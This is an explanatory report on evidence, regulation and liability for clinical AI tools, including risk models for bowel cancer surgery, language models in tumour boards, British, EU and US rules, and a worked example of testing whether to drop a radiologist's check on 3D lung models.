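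In the NXT trial of 254 patients, the CT estimate identified 86% of patients whose wire measurement showed a significant narrowing, and correctly ruled one out in 79% of the others. The estimate is much less reliable close to the threshold. Cook and colleagues pooled several studies in 2017 and found that CT values between 0.70 and 0.80 agreed with the wire measurement less than half the time, while values above 0.90 were nearly always right. Calcium in the artery walls and blurring from the heartbeat can also distort the result.

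In the SYNTAX III REVOLUTION trial, teams of surgeons and cardiologists changed their recommended treatment in 7% of 223 patients after seeing blood flow estimates computed from CT scans, and changed which arteries to treat in 12%. In a later study, FASTTRACK CABG, surgeons planned bypass operations for 114 patients using CT and flow estimates, without the usual catheter X-ray. This worked in all but one patient, and about 93% of the grafts were open on a scan a month later. The study had no comparison group, and grafts can fail years after surgery.

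During the operation, the surgeon sees the arteries and can measure the flow through each finished graft. That measurement can reveal a badly sewn graft in time to redo it, but it can't show whether an artery that wasn't scheduled for a graft needed one.

### Predicted risk in bowel cancer surgery

Lens powers, brain volumes and pressure ratios depend on the patient's body as it is now. A predicted risk concerns the future, and nobody can check it in a single patient, because a person with a 10% risk of dying either dies or survives.

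*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) describes a Danish model that predicts the risk of dying within a year of bowel cancer surgery. The investigators trained it on the registry records of 18,403 patients, validated it on 806 others and then used it in the care of 194. Each patient's predicted risk determined which of four groups they were placed in, and patients in higher-risk groups received more intensive care before, during and after the operation.

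Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of the 194 patients, compared with 28.0% of patients who had standard care. Medical complications fell from 37.3% to 23.7%. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* also reports 35% fewer readmissions and a possible saving of about 18,000 kroner per patient.

At the standard-care rate, 54 of the 194 patients would have had a severe complication, and 37 did. We can't tell whether the model prevented the other 17, because the hospital introduced its predictions together with the packages of extra care, such as physical training and better nutrition. A hospital that gave this care to everyone over 75, or to anyone a surgeon considered frail, might have done just as well. Staff, surgical technique or the mix of patients may also have changed between the two periods. Statistical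 adjustment can correct for differences in age and illness, but it can't separate the effects of two changes made at the same time.

### The AIDPRO-CRC trial

AIDPRO-CRC, a Danish randomised trial, keeps the packages the same and varies only how patients are assigned to them. In one group, a surgeon grades the patient's risk with the model's estimate on screen. In the other, an experienced surgeon does so without it. MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, an earlier copy of the registry entry, gives the four grades:

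| Package | Risk of death within a year |
|---|---|
| A | Below 1% |
| B | 1% to 5% |
| C | 5% to 15% |
| D | Above 15% |

The model grades each patient using 12 facts that the surgeon enters by hand. Surgeons may overrule the grade but must record doing so. Patients in packages C and D may wait two to four weeks longer for surgery while they build up their strength. If the grade is too high, the patient waits and the hospital spends money unnecessarily, but if it is too low, a frail patient has surgery with less preparation.

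The trial's aims have changed. At the time of the earlier entry, it had not begun recruiting and planned to include 1,600 patients. Its main outcome was complications within 30 days. According to a later copy, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, seven hospitals are enrolling a planned 1,200 patients, and the main hypothesis is now that AI will lower costs without making outcomes worse. The investigators chose the sample size to detect a saving of about $95 per patient.

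That number may be too small to determine safety. If 19% of patients in both groups had a severe complication, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 4.5 percentage points either way. The trial could therefore confirm the saving without ruling out four extra complications per 100 patients. If the two groups do equally well, the packages would be the most likely explanation for the earlier improvement, regardless of who did the grading.

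A simulation gives some idea of how often surgeons and the model will disagree. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues had four hospital teams discuss the same 24 patients, with the model's grade visible in half of the discussions. Overall, the teams and the model put similar shares of patients in the highest-risk group (29% and 33%). But judging by the published list of decisions, the teams' grade differed from the model's in 19 of 96 decisions, 15 of them about patients whom the model had placed in the two highest groups.

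The teams disagreed with the model's grade in 12 of the 48 decisions where they could see it and in 7 of the 48 where they couldn't. The numbers are small, but they suggest that these surgeons used their freedom to overrule the model. The teams also disagreed with one another. For one patient, one team recommended palliative care, another recommended radiation, and the other two left surgery open. One of the investigators, Ismail Gögenur, is also a contact for AIDPRO-CRC and a founder of the company that sells the meeting software used in the simulation.

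### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A model can rank patients well and still estimate their risks wrongly. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. Doubling every score wouldn't change that probability. A team that acts on thresholds such as 5% or 15% also needs the model to be calibrated, so that about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% die.

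Suppose a hospital checks a model on 1,000 past patients who all had ordinary care:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths predicted | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 2 | 1 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 | 5 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The model ranks the groups correctly but predicts 51 deaths when only 26 occurred. Perhaps surgery has become safer since the model's training data were collected. Under the Danish grades, the patients in the last row would get package D, although their actual risk of 10% belongs in C.

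The right threshold depends on what the extra care achieves and how much effort the team thinks it is worth. Suppose intensive preparation prevents a fifth of deaths, and the team is willing to prepare up to 50 patients to prevent one death. Preparation must then lower a patient's risk by at least two percentage points, or 1 in 50:

threshold = smallest worthwhile reduction ÷ share of deaths prevented = 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 10%

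With this threshold, the hospital would prepare everyone in the last two rows of the table. Preparation would prevent two of the ten deaths among the 100 patients in the last row, or one per 50 patients, as the team intended. It would also prevent two deaths among the 200 patients in the row above, but that is only one per 100. Because the model is badly calibrated, the team would put twice as much effort as it considered worthwhile into preventing each death in that row.

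A team willing to prepare 100 patients to prevent one death would set the threshold at 5%. The model's maker can't choose the threshold, because it depends on the hospital's staff, beds and priorities. To choose sensibly, a team needs to know how well the model is calibrated. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models*, a review of models for predicting complications of bowel cancer surgery, found that many studies didn't assess calibration properly.

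The calculation also assumes that preparation helps everyone in proportion to their risk. But physical training may help a patient with weak muscles much more than one whose risk comes from cancer that has already spread. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary predictions from models that try to estimate how much more a patient would gain from one treatment than from another. The Danish model makes only ordinary predictions, so it does not estimate how much each patient would gain from preparation.

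This limitation is most serious when the question is whether to operate at all. A 20% risk of dying within a year of surgery may be worth accepting if the same patient would have a 60% risk without it. A model trained only on people who had the operation can't estimate the risk without surgery. According to MedPath, the Danish model's intended use excludes deciding whether to operate.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

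Suppose a model correctly predicts an 18% risk of death under ordinary care for each of 100 patients. Because of this prediction, they all get package D, which prevents a third of the deaths, so 12 patients die instead of 18. Compared with this result, the prediction will look too high. If the model's developers then retrain it on these results without accounting for the care patients received, it will predict a 12% risk for similar patients. The next 100 will get package C, and deaths may rise again towards 18.

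A team may decide not to operate because the predicted risk is high. If the patient then dies of the cancer, the prediction looks right, and nobody finds out whether surgery would have helped.

Lens formulas largely avoid this problem. A formula predicts the result of implanting a particular lens, and the surgeon implants that lens, so the outcome is a fair test of the prediction. A risk model would similarly need to predict the risk under a stated package of care. Hospitals can help by recording which package each patient received and by keeping a comparison group whose care doesn't depend on the model. AIDPRO-CRC has such a group, but those patients also receive the packages, so their results won't show what the risk would have been under the older standard care.

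### How often AI changes the plans of cancer meetings

In many hospitals, a multidisciplinary meeting recommends whether to operate on a cancer. In recent studies of these meetings, the AI is usually a language model that reads a case summary and recommends treatment in words.

Most of the studies measure only how often the AI agrees with the specialists. In the largest bowel cancer study that Nikitaras and colleagues review, three language models agreed with the specialists' meeting in 62.5% to 65.4% of 1,423 cases. In a separate review, Bakir and colleagues describe a comparison of 599 patients with gynaecological cancers, in which the AI assigned the same stage as the meeting in 77% of cases. Disagreements about surgery were most pronounced in recurrent ovarian and cervical cancer.

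Agreement rates don't show whose recommendation was better when the AI and the meeting differed. In a study of 100 bowel cancer patients, the meeting followed the German guideline in 94% of the cases where its pre-treatment recommendation differed substantially from the AI's. High agreement may also depend on a human judgement in the case summary. For 30 patients whose cancer had spread to the liver, agreement rose from 67% to 93% once the AI was told whether surgeons could potentially remove the tumours, and deciding that is a large part of the meeting's work.

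Only a few studies report whether the AI changed anything:

- In a prospective study of meetings on several kinds of cancer, AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, according to Nikitaras and colleagues.
- *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a study of stage II colon cancer in which the meeting reconsidered cases where it had disagreed with the AI. It changed its recommendation on drug treatment after surgery in about half of them, or roughly 15% of all cases.
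- Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, report one change in 17 cases.

The colon cancer figure may partly reflect the second discussion, since people sometimes change their minds when they reconsider a case, even without help. The studies also count changed recommendations, which aren't necessarily better.

The one decision changed in the head and neck study was probably changed for the better. The specialists first reached their decisions as usual, then looked at recommendations from two language models. The ethics committee allowed a change only if the AI had raised something that the specialists had overlooked or misjudged. Here, one model pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. But the specialists also reported potentially dangerous advice in 27% of their ratings of that model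 and 17% of those of the other. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so stronger ones might do better. The results support using such a model to look for omissions after the specialists have decided, but not to make the decision.

### What the accepted numbers have in common

It would be convenient if surgeons accepted a number only when the outcome returns quickly, studies have tested the number together with the action, and errors are recoverable. The examples fit this pattern only in part:

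| Number | When the outcome is known | Evidence for acting on it | If the number is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens power | Within weeks | Measured results of past operations | Glasses or a new lens |
| Brain volumes | After about three months | Randomised trials that used them to select patients | A patient wrongly refused treatment may stay disabled |
| Blood flow from CT | After months or years | Changes in plans and one small study without a comparison group | The surgeon can redo a bad graft, but may leave out one that the patient needed |
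| Risk of death within a year | After a year | A before-and-after study, with a randomised trial under way | The surgeon can change the grade until the operation |
| AI-made lung model | Partly during the operation | Studies of surgeons with and without a model, but none of dropping the second check | The surgeon may divide the wrong artery |

Surgeons could improve lens formulas through use because they saw the results quickly and could correct errors. Errors by stroke software can't be corrected in this way, because dead brain tissue doesn't recover. Doctors accepted the software anyway because randomised trials had shown that patients selected in this way benefited greatly, and because brain tissue dies during any delay. Strong evidence that acting on a number helps patients can therefore justify relying on it even when an error does permanent harm. Without such evidence, a team needs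 to be able to detect and correct errors in time.

Lung surgery also gives some quick feedback, but the surgeon who exposes the vessels already knows what the model predicts. Measuring a patient's eyes after cataract surgery is a more independent test, because the person who takes the measurements doesn't need to know what the formula predicted.

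## What do regulators, courts and professional bodies require?

Even with good evidence for replacing a second reader with AI, a hospital might not be allowed to do it. Regulators authorise software for a stated intended use, such as marking suspicious spots on a mammogram. Other laws may reserve part of the work for a qualified person, even if the software is authorised to do it. For example, software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own has European certification, but using it that way in a British hospital would conflict with the country's radiation rules. If a patient is harmed, negligence and product liability law determine who pays.

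### Britain requires one trained person, not two

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, or IR(ME)R, cover X-rays, CT, nuclear medicine and radiotherapy in England, Wales and Scotland. The employer, usually the hospital, must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every exposure. Adequately trained "operators", whom the employer has formally entitled to do particular tasks, carry out the practical work.

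These rules have covered AI since an amendment took effect on 1 October 2024. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) define clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications", and extend the meaning of "equipment" to any software that directly assists an operator with that evaluation. A hospital must therefore list such software in its equipment inventory, with the company, brand, current version, and the years it installed the product and that version.

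The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* is clearest on autonomy, stating that software "may be used to support clinical evaluation but cannot be used autonomously". The guidance isn't binding, and only a court could give a definitive ruling. But the regulations support the same conclusion, because they treat software as something that assists an operator, and software that reads alone doesn't do that. The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, advice for England that predates the amendment, also says that only trained people can be responsible for the evaluation.

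None of this requires a second reader. A British screening service could let one radiologist read most mammograms, as in MASAI, without breaking IR(ME)R, but it would still have to follow the screening programme's own standards. It could not leave low-risk mammograms unread, as the AI strategy in Córdoba did. Having radiologists sign automatic chest X-ray reports without looking at the images would probably not satisfy the rule, because they would be interpreting the software's report rather than the information from the exposure.

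It is less clear how the rules apply to a surgeon's 3D lung model, and the guidance doesn't discuss this case. A radiologist will normally have reported the CT scan, so the hospital has its recorded evaluation even if nobody compares the model with the scan. But a surgeon who uses the model to decide which arteries to divide is arguably interpreting the scan and its implications too. If so, the surgeon needs training and entitlement as an operator, and the modelling software belongs in the inventory. A hospital could settle the question with the medical physics expert that IR(ME)R requires it to appoint, before surgeons start relying on the models.

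IR(ME)R applies only where there is ionising radiation, so it doesn't cover MRI, ultrasound, retinal photographs, pathology slides or risk scores. It covers software that outlines a tumour on a CT scan but not software that does the same on an MRI scan, although an error could harm the patient just as much. The Danish model for bowel cancer surgery would also fall outside the regulations.

Other law still applies to these tools. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, tells hospitals to check whether a tool is a medical device and whether data-protection rules on automated decisions apply. Those rules restrict some significant decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement. An all-clear that no clinician has looked at could raise the question of whether they apply, even when the image came from an MRI scanner.

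### What the 2026 review would change

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, 77% to 88% of respondents in each group thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists human oversight among the points respondents wanted to keep, but describes views on liability as split.

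The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, including one for staged authorisation. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to learner drivers' plates. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that a maker could first supply a product, with extra risk controls, to hospitals that have shown they are ready for it, while gathering evidence for full authorisation. For software meant to replace a second reader, an obvious control would be to keep the second reader during that stage.

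The Commission also found that makers declare many of their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class, so regulators have a limited understanding of the products' risks. Some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals use them. A team told that its planning software is "registered" should therefore ask whether anyone other than the maker has assessed it.

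Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes a separate procedure for software updates, in which the maker would set out a plan for future changes, and limits on them, in advance. This would help a hospital whose evidence comes from an older version, but the hospital would still need to know whether the new version makes mistakes on different cases from the old one.

The Commission says contracts should divide duties between the AI's maker and the hospital, so that front-line staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink". A liability sink is a person who is blamed for a system's failure without having had a realistic chance to prevent it. A lone radiologist who has to read a long list of AI-cleared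 films could be in that position.

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepted all 44 recommendations. But law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), notes that the response makes no immediate legal changes. A British hospital deciding now whether to let AI replace its second readers therefore has to follow the existing rules.

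Those rules may eventually loosen. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports a government commission's proposal that oversight of AI capable of autonomous decisions should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals. The comparison is partly useful, because doctors also start under supervision and gain independence gradually. But an update can change an AI system's abilities overnight, and a blind spot in one product can affect every hospital that bought it.

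### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the risk class of software depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses products in all three classes. The maker must support the intended use with clinical evidence, but the regulation doesn't set how many doctors must read an image, so a company could get certification for autonomous reporting.

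The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

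How much oversight the Act requires depends on a system's risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't clearly require a doctor to check every result. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by face recognition, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis or an operation.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including some systems for triaging emergency patients, and from August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of most of the Act's direct requirements. The medical device rules apply in the meantime.

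National rules can be much stricter about who reads the images. Germany's mammography programme requires two doctors to read every mammogram independently, which is why PRAIM kept both. Dropping one would require a suitable product and a change to the programme's rules. In Germany's newer lung cancer screening, however, which uses CT scans, the first radiologist must use detection software. A second radiologist reads the scan only if the first finds something suspicious, so one doctor with software can clear a scan.

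### The United States

American law doesn't require double reading of mammograms, but federal quality standards do require a qualified doctor to interpret each one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts imaging software into categories according to its role:

| FDA category | What the software does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Moves scans that look urgent up the reading list | Reading every scan, flagged or not |
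| Detection aid | Marks suspicious places on an image | Reading the image and judging the marks |
| Diagnostic aid | Helps to judge, for example, how likely a lesion is to be cancer | Making the diagnosis |
| Image processing | Outlines and measures anatomy or builds 3D models | Interpreting the result |
| Retinal diagnostic software | Reports whether disease is present | Examining the patients it refers |

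The FDA uses "triage" more narrowly than the screening trials do. An FDA triage product changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, but the radiologist still reads all of them. In MASAI, the AI score determined how many people read a mammogram, and in the Córdoba trial it determined whether anyone read it. Authorisation to reorder scans is not evidence that a product can determine how many readers a scan needs, or whether it needs any.

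Software that builds lung models would usually belong in the image-processing category. Authorisation in that category doesn't prove that a surgeon can safely rely on the model without comparing it with the scan. American doctors may generally use a device outside its authorised use, because the FDA regulates products rather than the practice of medicine, but a patient's lawyer could use that against them.

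Some decision-support software isn't legally a medical device. To be exempt under a law passed in 2016, the software must support a health professional's decision using ordinary medical information, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, even if the basis for its recommendations is clear.

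The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency expects the maker to explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation, how it was tested and what its limits are. The exemption is harder to justify in emergencies, because the doctor may not have time to review that explanation. The revision is more lenient on software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

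A risk model that uses a few typed-in facts, like the Danish one, might qualify for this exemption in the United States. A surgeon could check that the patient's age and blood results were right and see which of them raised the risk. That review could satisfy the law, but it wouldn't show whether the model is well calibrated, which is the most important question about its risk estimate.

### Who answers for harm in England

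In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement isn't legally binding. No case law yet clarifies the standard of care for AI tools.

The law firm Clyde & Co expects the ordinary test for medical negligence to remain central (*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). Under the Bolam case, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. The later Bolitho case added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. A clinician who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough, or fails to oversee its output, risks failing this test.

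A clinician who refuses to use a good tool may also be negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is effective at finding cancer. But disagreeing with even a very accurate tool isn't careless if the doctor has a good reason, such as a spot that hasn't changed since an earlier mammogram.

The same test would apply to a team that drops its second reader. In breast screening, an expert witness could cite a large randomised trial in support of one reader with AI. A team that relies on unchecked lung models in surgery would find its decision harder to defend. Practice varies, so it might well find respected surgeons who work the same way. But it would also have to explain, without a trial to cite, why it was logical to skip a check that could have revealed an artery missing from the model.

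NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating organisation far more likely than claims against developers. An NHS trust has a duty of care to its patients that it can't delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective. It is also liable for the negligence of its employees. The trust may be able to recover money from the developer afterwards, but that is much easier if their contract includes an indemnity.

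A patient injured because of an AI error can still be left without compensation. Suppose a surgeon reasonably relies on a lung model that turns out to be wrong, and the patient is injured. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no negligence and that the claim therefore fails. The patient could claim against the maker, but Britain's product liability law dates from 1987, and standalone software doesn't fit its definition of a product well. A CT scanner with built-in AI might count as a product when a separate planning program does not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the definition. The EU has already extended its own definition to software in a new directive, which member states must apply from December 2026.

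It may also be difficult to prove that the error caused the harm. The patient has to show what would probably have happened with proper care, and it may be impossible to reproduce what the AI would have displayed if the clinician had used it properly. The hospital's records of software versions and overruled results therefore matter to both the patient and the defence.

NHS Resolution advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It regards AI as supporting clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". Its indemnity covers AI used in ordinary NHS care and in pilot projects, and even unapproved use by staff in the course of their employment. It doesn't cover the defence of a criminal charge of gross negligence. A hospital therefore keeps its cover when it tries out a new reading arrangement, but this doesn't make the arrangement lawful or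 safe.

### How mock jurors treat a missed finding

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how AI might influence them. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The descriptions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

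| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, its error gave the radiologist little or no protection. Participants were more lenient when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

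The order of reading may matter too. In a follow-up published in 2026, about three quarters of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with about half when the radiologist read it both before and after. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore have a legal advantage, as well as giving the team an independent finding.

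Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and didn't deliberate as a jury, so the percentages are no guide to the outcome of a real trial. They are even less useful in England, where judges decide negligence claims without a jury.

The pattern is still worrying for a service that uses arbitration. The London arbiters were usually right when they overruled the AI, but a lawsuit would involve a woman whose cancer they had dismissed, and the court would know that the AI had been right. A radiologist who fears that lawsuit may recall everyone the AI flags, which would remove much of the benefit of arbitration. A court could judge the decision more fairly if it were told how often the AI raises false alarms.

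### Where the professions stand

Three British professional bodies want clinicians to remain in charge of AI in imaging and to keep oversight for as long as a product is in use. *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (Society of Radiographers, 2026) presents a joint statement by the Society, the Royal College of Radiologists and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine. According to the statement, AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise", and regulation should treat a trained, adequately staffed workforce as a condition of patient safety. This position is hard to reconcile with any plan to use AI mainly because there aren't enough radiologists.

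The slogan "enhance, not replace" is ambiguous about second readers. When one reader works with AI, a clinician still judges every patient, but the software has replaced another clinician's work. The slogan clearly excludes only having nobody read the image, and radiologists disagree even about that. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous imaging AI needed much more rigorous testing before the agency could be confident it was safe. Nash and colleagues, as described earlier, were more open to autonomous reports on normal chest X-rays.

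The American Diabetes Association's standards of care accept FDA-authorised AI for diabetic eye screening, which many patients would otherwise miss.

Professional bodies agree more closely on liability. The British imaging bodies want clear responsibilities set for makers, hospitals and professionals. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health-profession regulators, wants those regulators to be able to set out who is responsible for what, and at which point. Neither request includes guidance for a surgical team on what to do with a lung model. The joint statement covers diagnostic imaging and radiotherapy, and leaves open whether a radiologist, a second surgeon or nobody should check the anatomy before the operation.

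## How does a team judge that one reader is enough, and what must it record?

In this invented example, a thoracic unit removes lung segments from about 130 patients a year. Software builds a 3D model from each CT scan, a radiologist compares the model with the scan and corrects it, and a surgeon plans the operation on the corrected model. The unit wants to know whether the surgeon could make that comparison alone.

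Published guidance covers much of what the unit needs to do. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) sets minimum standards for introducing imaging AI in British hospitals. In England, the safety standard DCB0160 covers how care organisations manage the risks of their software, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended it to medical devices. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for researchers reporting early tests of AI in live care, but a hospital's own test raises the same questions. In the United States, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in May 2026 (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026).

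The British documents mainly cover adding software, which is a different decision from removing a person's check. The right-hand column below therefore lists precautions inferred from the evidence. Guidance in the middle column comes from the Royal College of Radiologists unless another source is named.

| Step | Published guidance | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | Define the problem and where it arises in the patient's care | Name the check to drop and everything else it does |
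| 2. Confirm the intended use | Match the maker's stated purpose to the problem | Look for any requirement that a particular person reviews the output |
| 3. Find evidence | Look for results in similar patients and the same role | Look for a study in which only the second check differs |
| 4. Fix the tolerated loss | Agree an acceptable level of performance | Set a limit on extra errors before seeing any results |
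| 5. Test locally | Run the AI in the background on real patients, and on known cases. DECIDE-AI: report how, and by whom, the final decision was reached | Use consecutive cases and record each person's findings separately |
| 6. Measure error overlap | See which of the reporters' misses the AI finds, and the reverse | Count the errors that only the second person finds |
| 7. List cases that keep a second person | Ask when the tool shouldn't be used | Write the list before the test |
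| 8. Name who decides and who may stop it | Agree who takes decisions and what happens in a safety emergency. DCB0160: analyse the clinical risks | Name the people who would resume the check |

### Before the test

A proposal to "use AI for segment planning" is too vague to test. The unit could write that, for planned segment removals, only a surgeon, and no longer a radiologist, will compare the model with the CT scan. If the surgeons intend to plan from the model without going back to the scan, the unit needs to say so, because that is riskier and needs its own test.

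The unit also has to find out what else the radiologist does during the check. A radiologist will normally have reported the whole scan already. In a draft of its reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists expects reporters to review neighbouring organs as well as the one in question, or to make sure someone else does. But a radiologist who reopens the scan to check a model may notice a second nodule that the report missed, and dropping the check would lose that chance. In its deployment guidance, the College asks hospitals to record how well the existing service performs before they change it. For this unit, that means counting how often the radiologist corrects a model and recording what else they notice.

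The manufacturer's intended use may require a radiologist to review each model. If so, the unit can't drop the check and stay within that use, however good its own results are. Even if the intended use doesn't require the check, regulatory approval doesn't necessarily mean that a product is effective in a particular setting, as the Royal College of Radiologists warns. Gleeson and colleagues cite an analysis that found no scientific proof of efficacy for 64 of 100 radiology products with European certification. That analysis is at least three years old, so the share without proof may be lower now.

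The team next looks for a study that tested dropping the radiologist's check. None of the studies described earlier did. Evidence on AI in surgery more broadly is also thin. Maheta, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trustworthiness in the Perioperative Period for Patients with Serious Illness*, found 81 studies of AI used around the time of an operation. Only six were prospective, 73 used AI to predict patient outcomes, and one used it for decision support. The review excluded studies that used only imaging or pathology data, and its search ended by July 2024, so it doesn't show how many studies of lung models exist. But it suggests researchers had rarely tested AI on surgical decisions as surgeons made them.

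Published studies may also leave out details that the unit needs. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies against the DECIDE-AI reporting checklist. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items, such as their objectives, but only 30% of the AI-specific items, such as the software version, the handling of poor-quality data and how often users disagreed with the AI. Nine of the studies came out before the checklist did, so they couldn't have followed it. A hospital that relies on a study that omits these details may be unable to tell whether the results apply to the product it has bought.

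A breast service that wants to copy MASAI can start from that large trial's evidence, so it needs a local test mainly to confirm that the software works with its own machines and patients. The thoracic unit has no such trial, so most of its evidence has to come from its own test.

### How much loss to accept

The unit defines a serious error as one that would change which vessel or airway the surgeon divides or preserves. It sets a limit of one extra serious error per 100 operations and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. By the 3/n rule, it needs at least 300 patients with no extra serious errors.

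At 130 operations a year, the limit allows 13 extra serious errors in ten years. Surgeons would notice some of them during the operation, but a unit that considers 13 too many could halve the limit. It would then need to test 600 patients without finding an extra serious error. Gleeson and colleagues recommend that radiologists define such measures together with clinicians who know what each step means for the patient. This is good advice here because a radiologist may not know which missing branches are dangerous, and a surgeon may not know which ones are easy to overlook.

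The limit should also reflect what the unit gains. If each check takes 15 minutes, dropping it for everyone saves about 33 hours of a radiologist's time a year. In a large breast screening programme, removing the second reader saves tens of thousands of readings, which may determine whether women get their results on time. A thoracic unit could reasonably conclude that saving 33 hours isn't worth any added risk, and keep the check.

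If the team goes on, it should decide before the test which patients might need the radiologist most. This unit picks patients whose scan had no contrast dye, who have had lung surgery before, or who have a tumour near the hilum. Staff can identify these patients from the request and the radiology report, without tracing any vessels. The team should write the list first because, after six errors, someone can nearly always find a description that fits only those six patients.

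Some patients need a second person whatever the test shows. They include anyone whose scan the software can't process, anyone outside its intended use and anyone whose surgeon is unsure.

### Running the test

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends "shadow mode", in which the AI runs on real patients but nobody uses its findings. The thoracic unit already uses its software, so it needs to run the new arrangement in the background instead. The surgeon lists the relevant vessels and airways from the scan, opens the model, corrects it and commits to a plan. The radiologist checks the original model as usual, without seeing the surgeon's corrections. The surgeon sees the radiologist's findings after committing to the plan but before operating, so every patient in the test still gets both checks.

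Collecting 400 patients in this way would take three years. The unit can get most of its data sooner by running the current software on the stored scans of its last 400 consecutive patients. Surgeons who didn't operate on those patients plan the operations again, and a radiologist checks the models. Two other specialists decide what the actual anatomy was from the scans and operation records. Because the patients are consecutive, the test includes awkward scans as often as they occur in practice.

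The College also suggests testing extra positive and negative cases from the hospital's own files, which for this unit might be 40 scans with rare arteries. These help find weaknesses, but the unit shouldn't add them to the 400 when it calculates error rates, because the combined set would no longer represent its ordinary patients.

Surgeons may behave differently when no patient is waiting, and a test on stored scans can't show this. After that test, the unit should therefore run the live version for a few months. A few months is too short to measure rare errors, but it can show whether surgeons with a busy operating list still trace the vessels before opening the model.

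### Which result leads to which answer

In the test, 24 of the 400 models contain a serious error:

| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon found it | 14 | 2 |
| Surgeon missed it | 6 | 2 |

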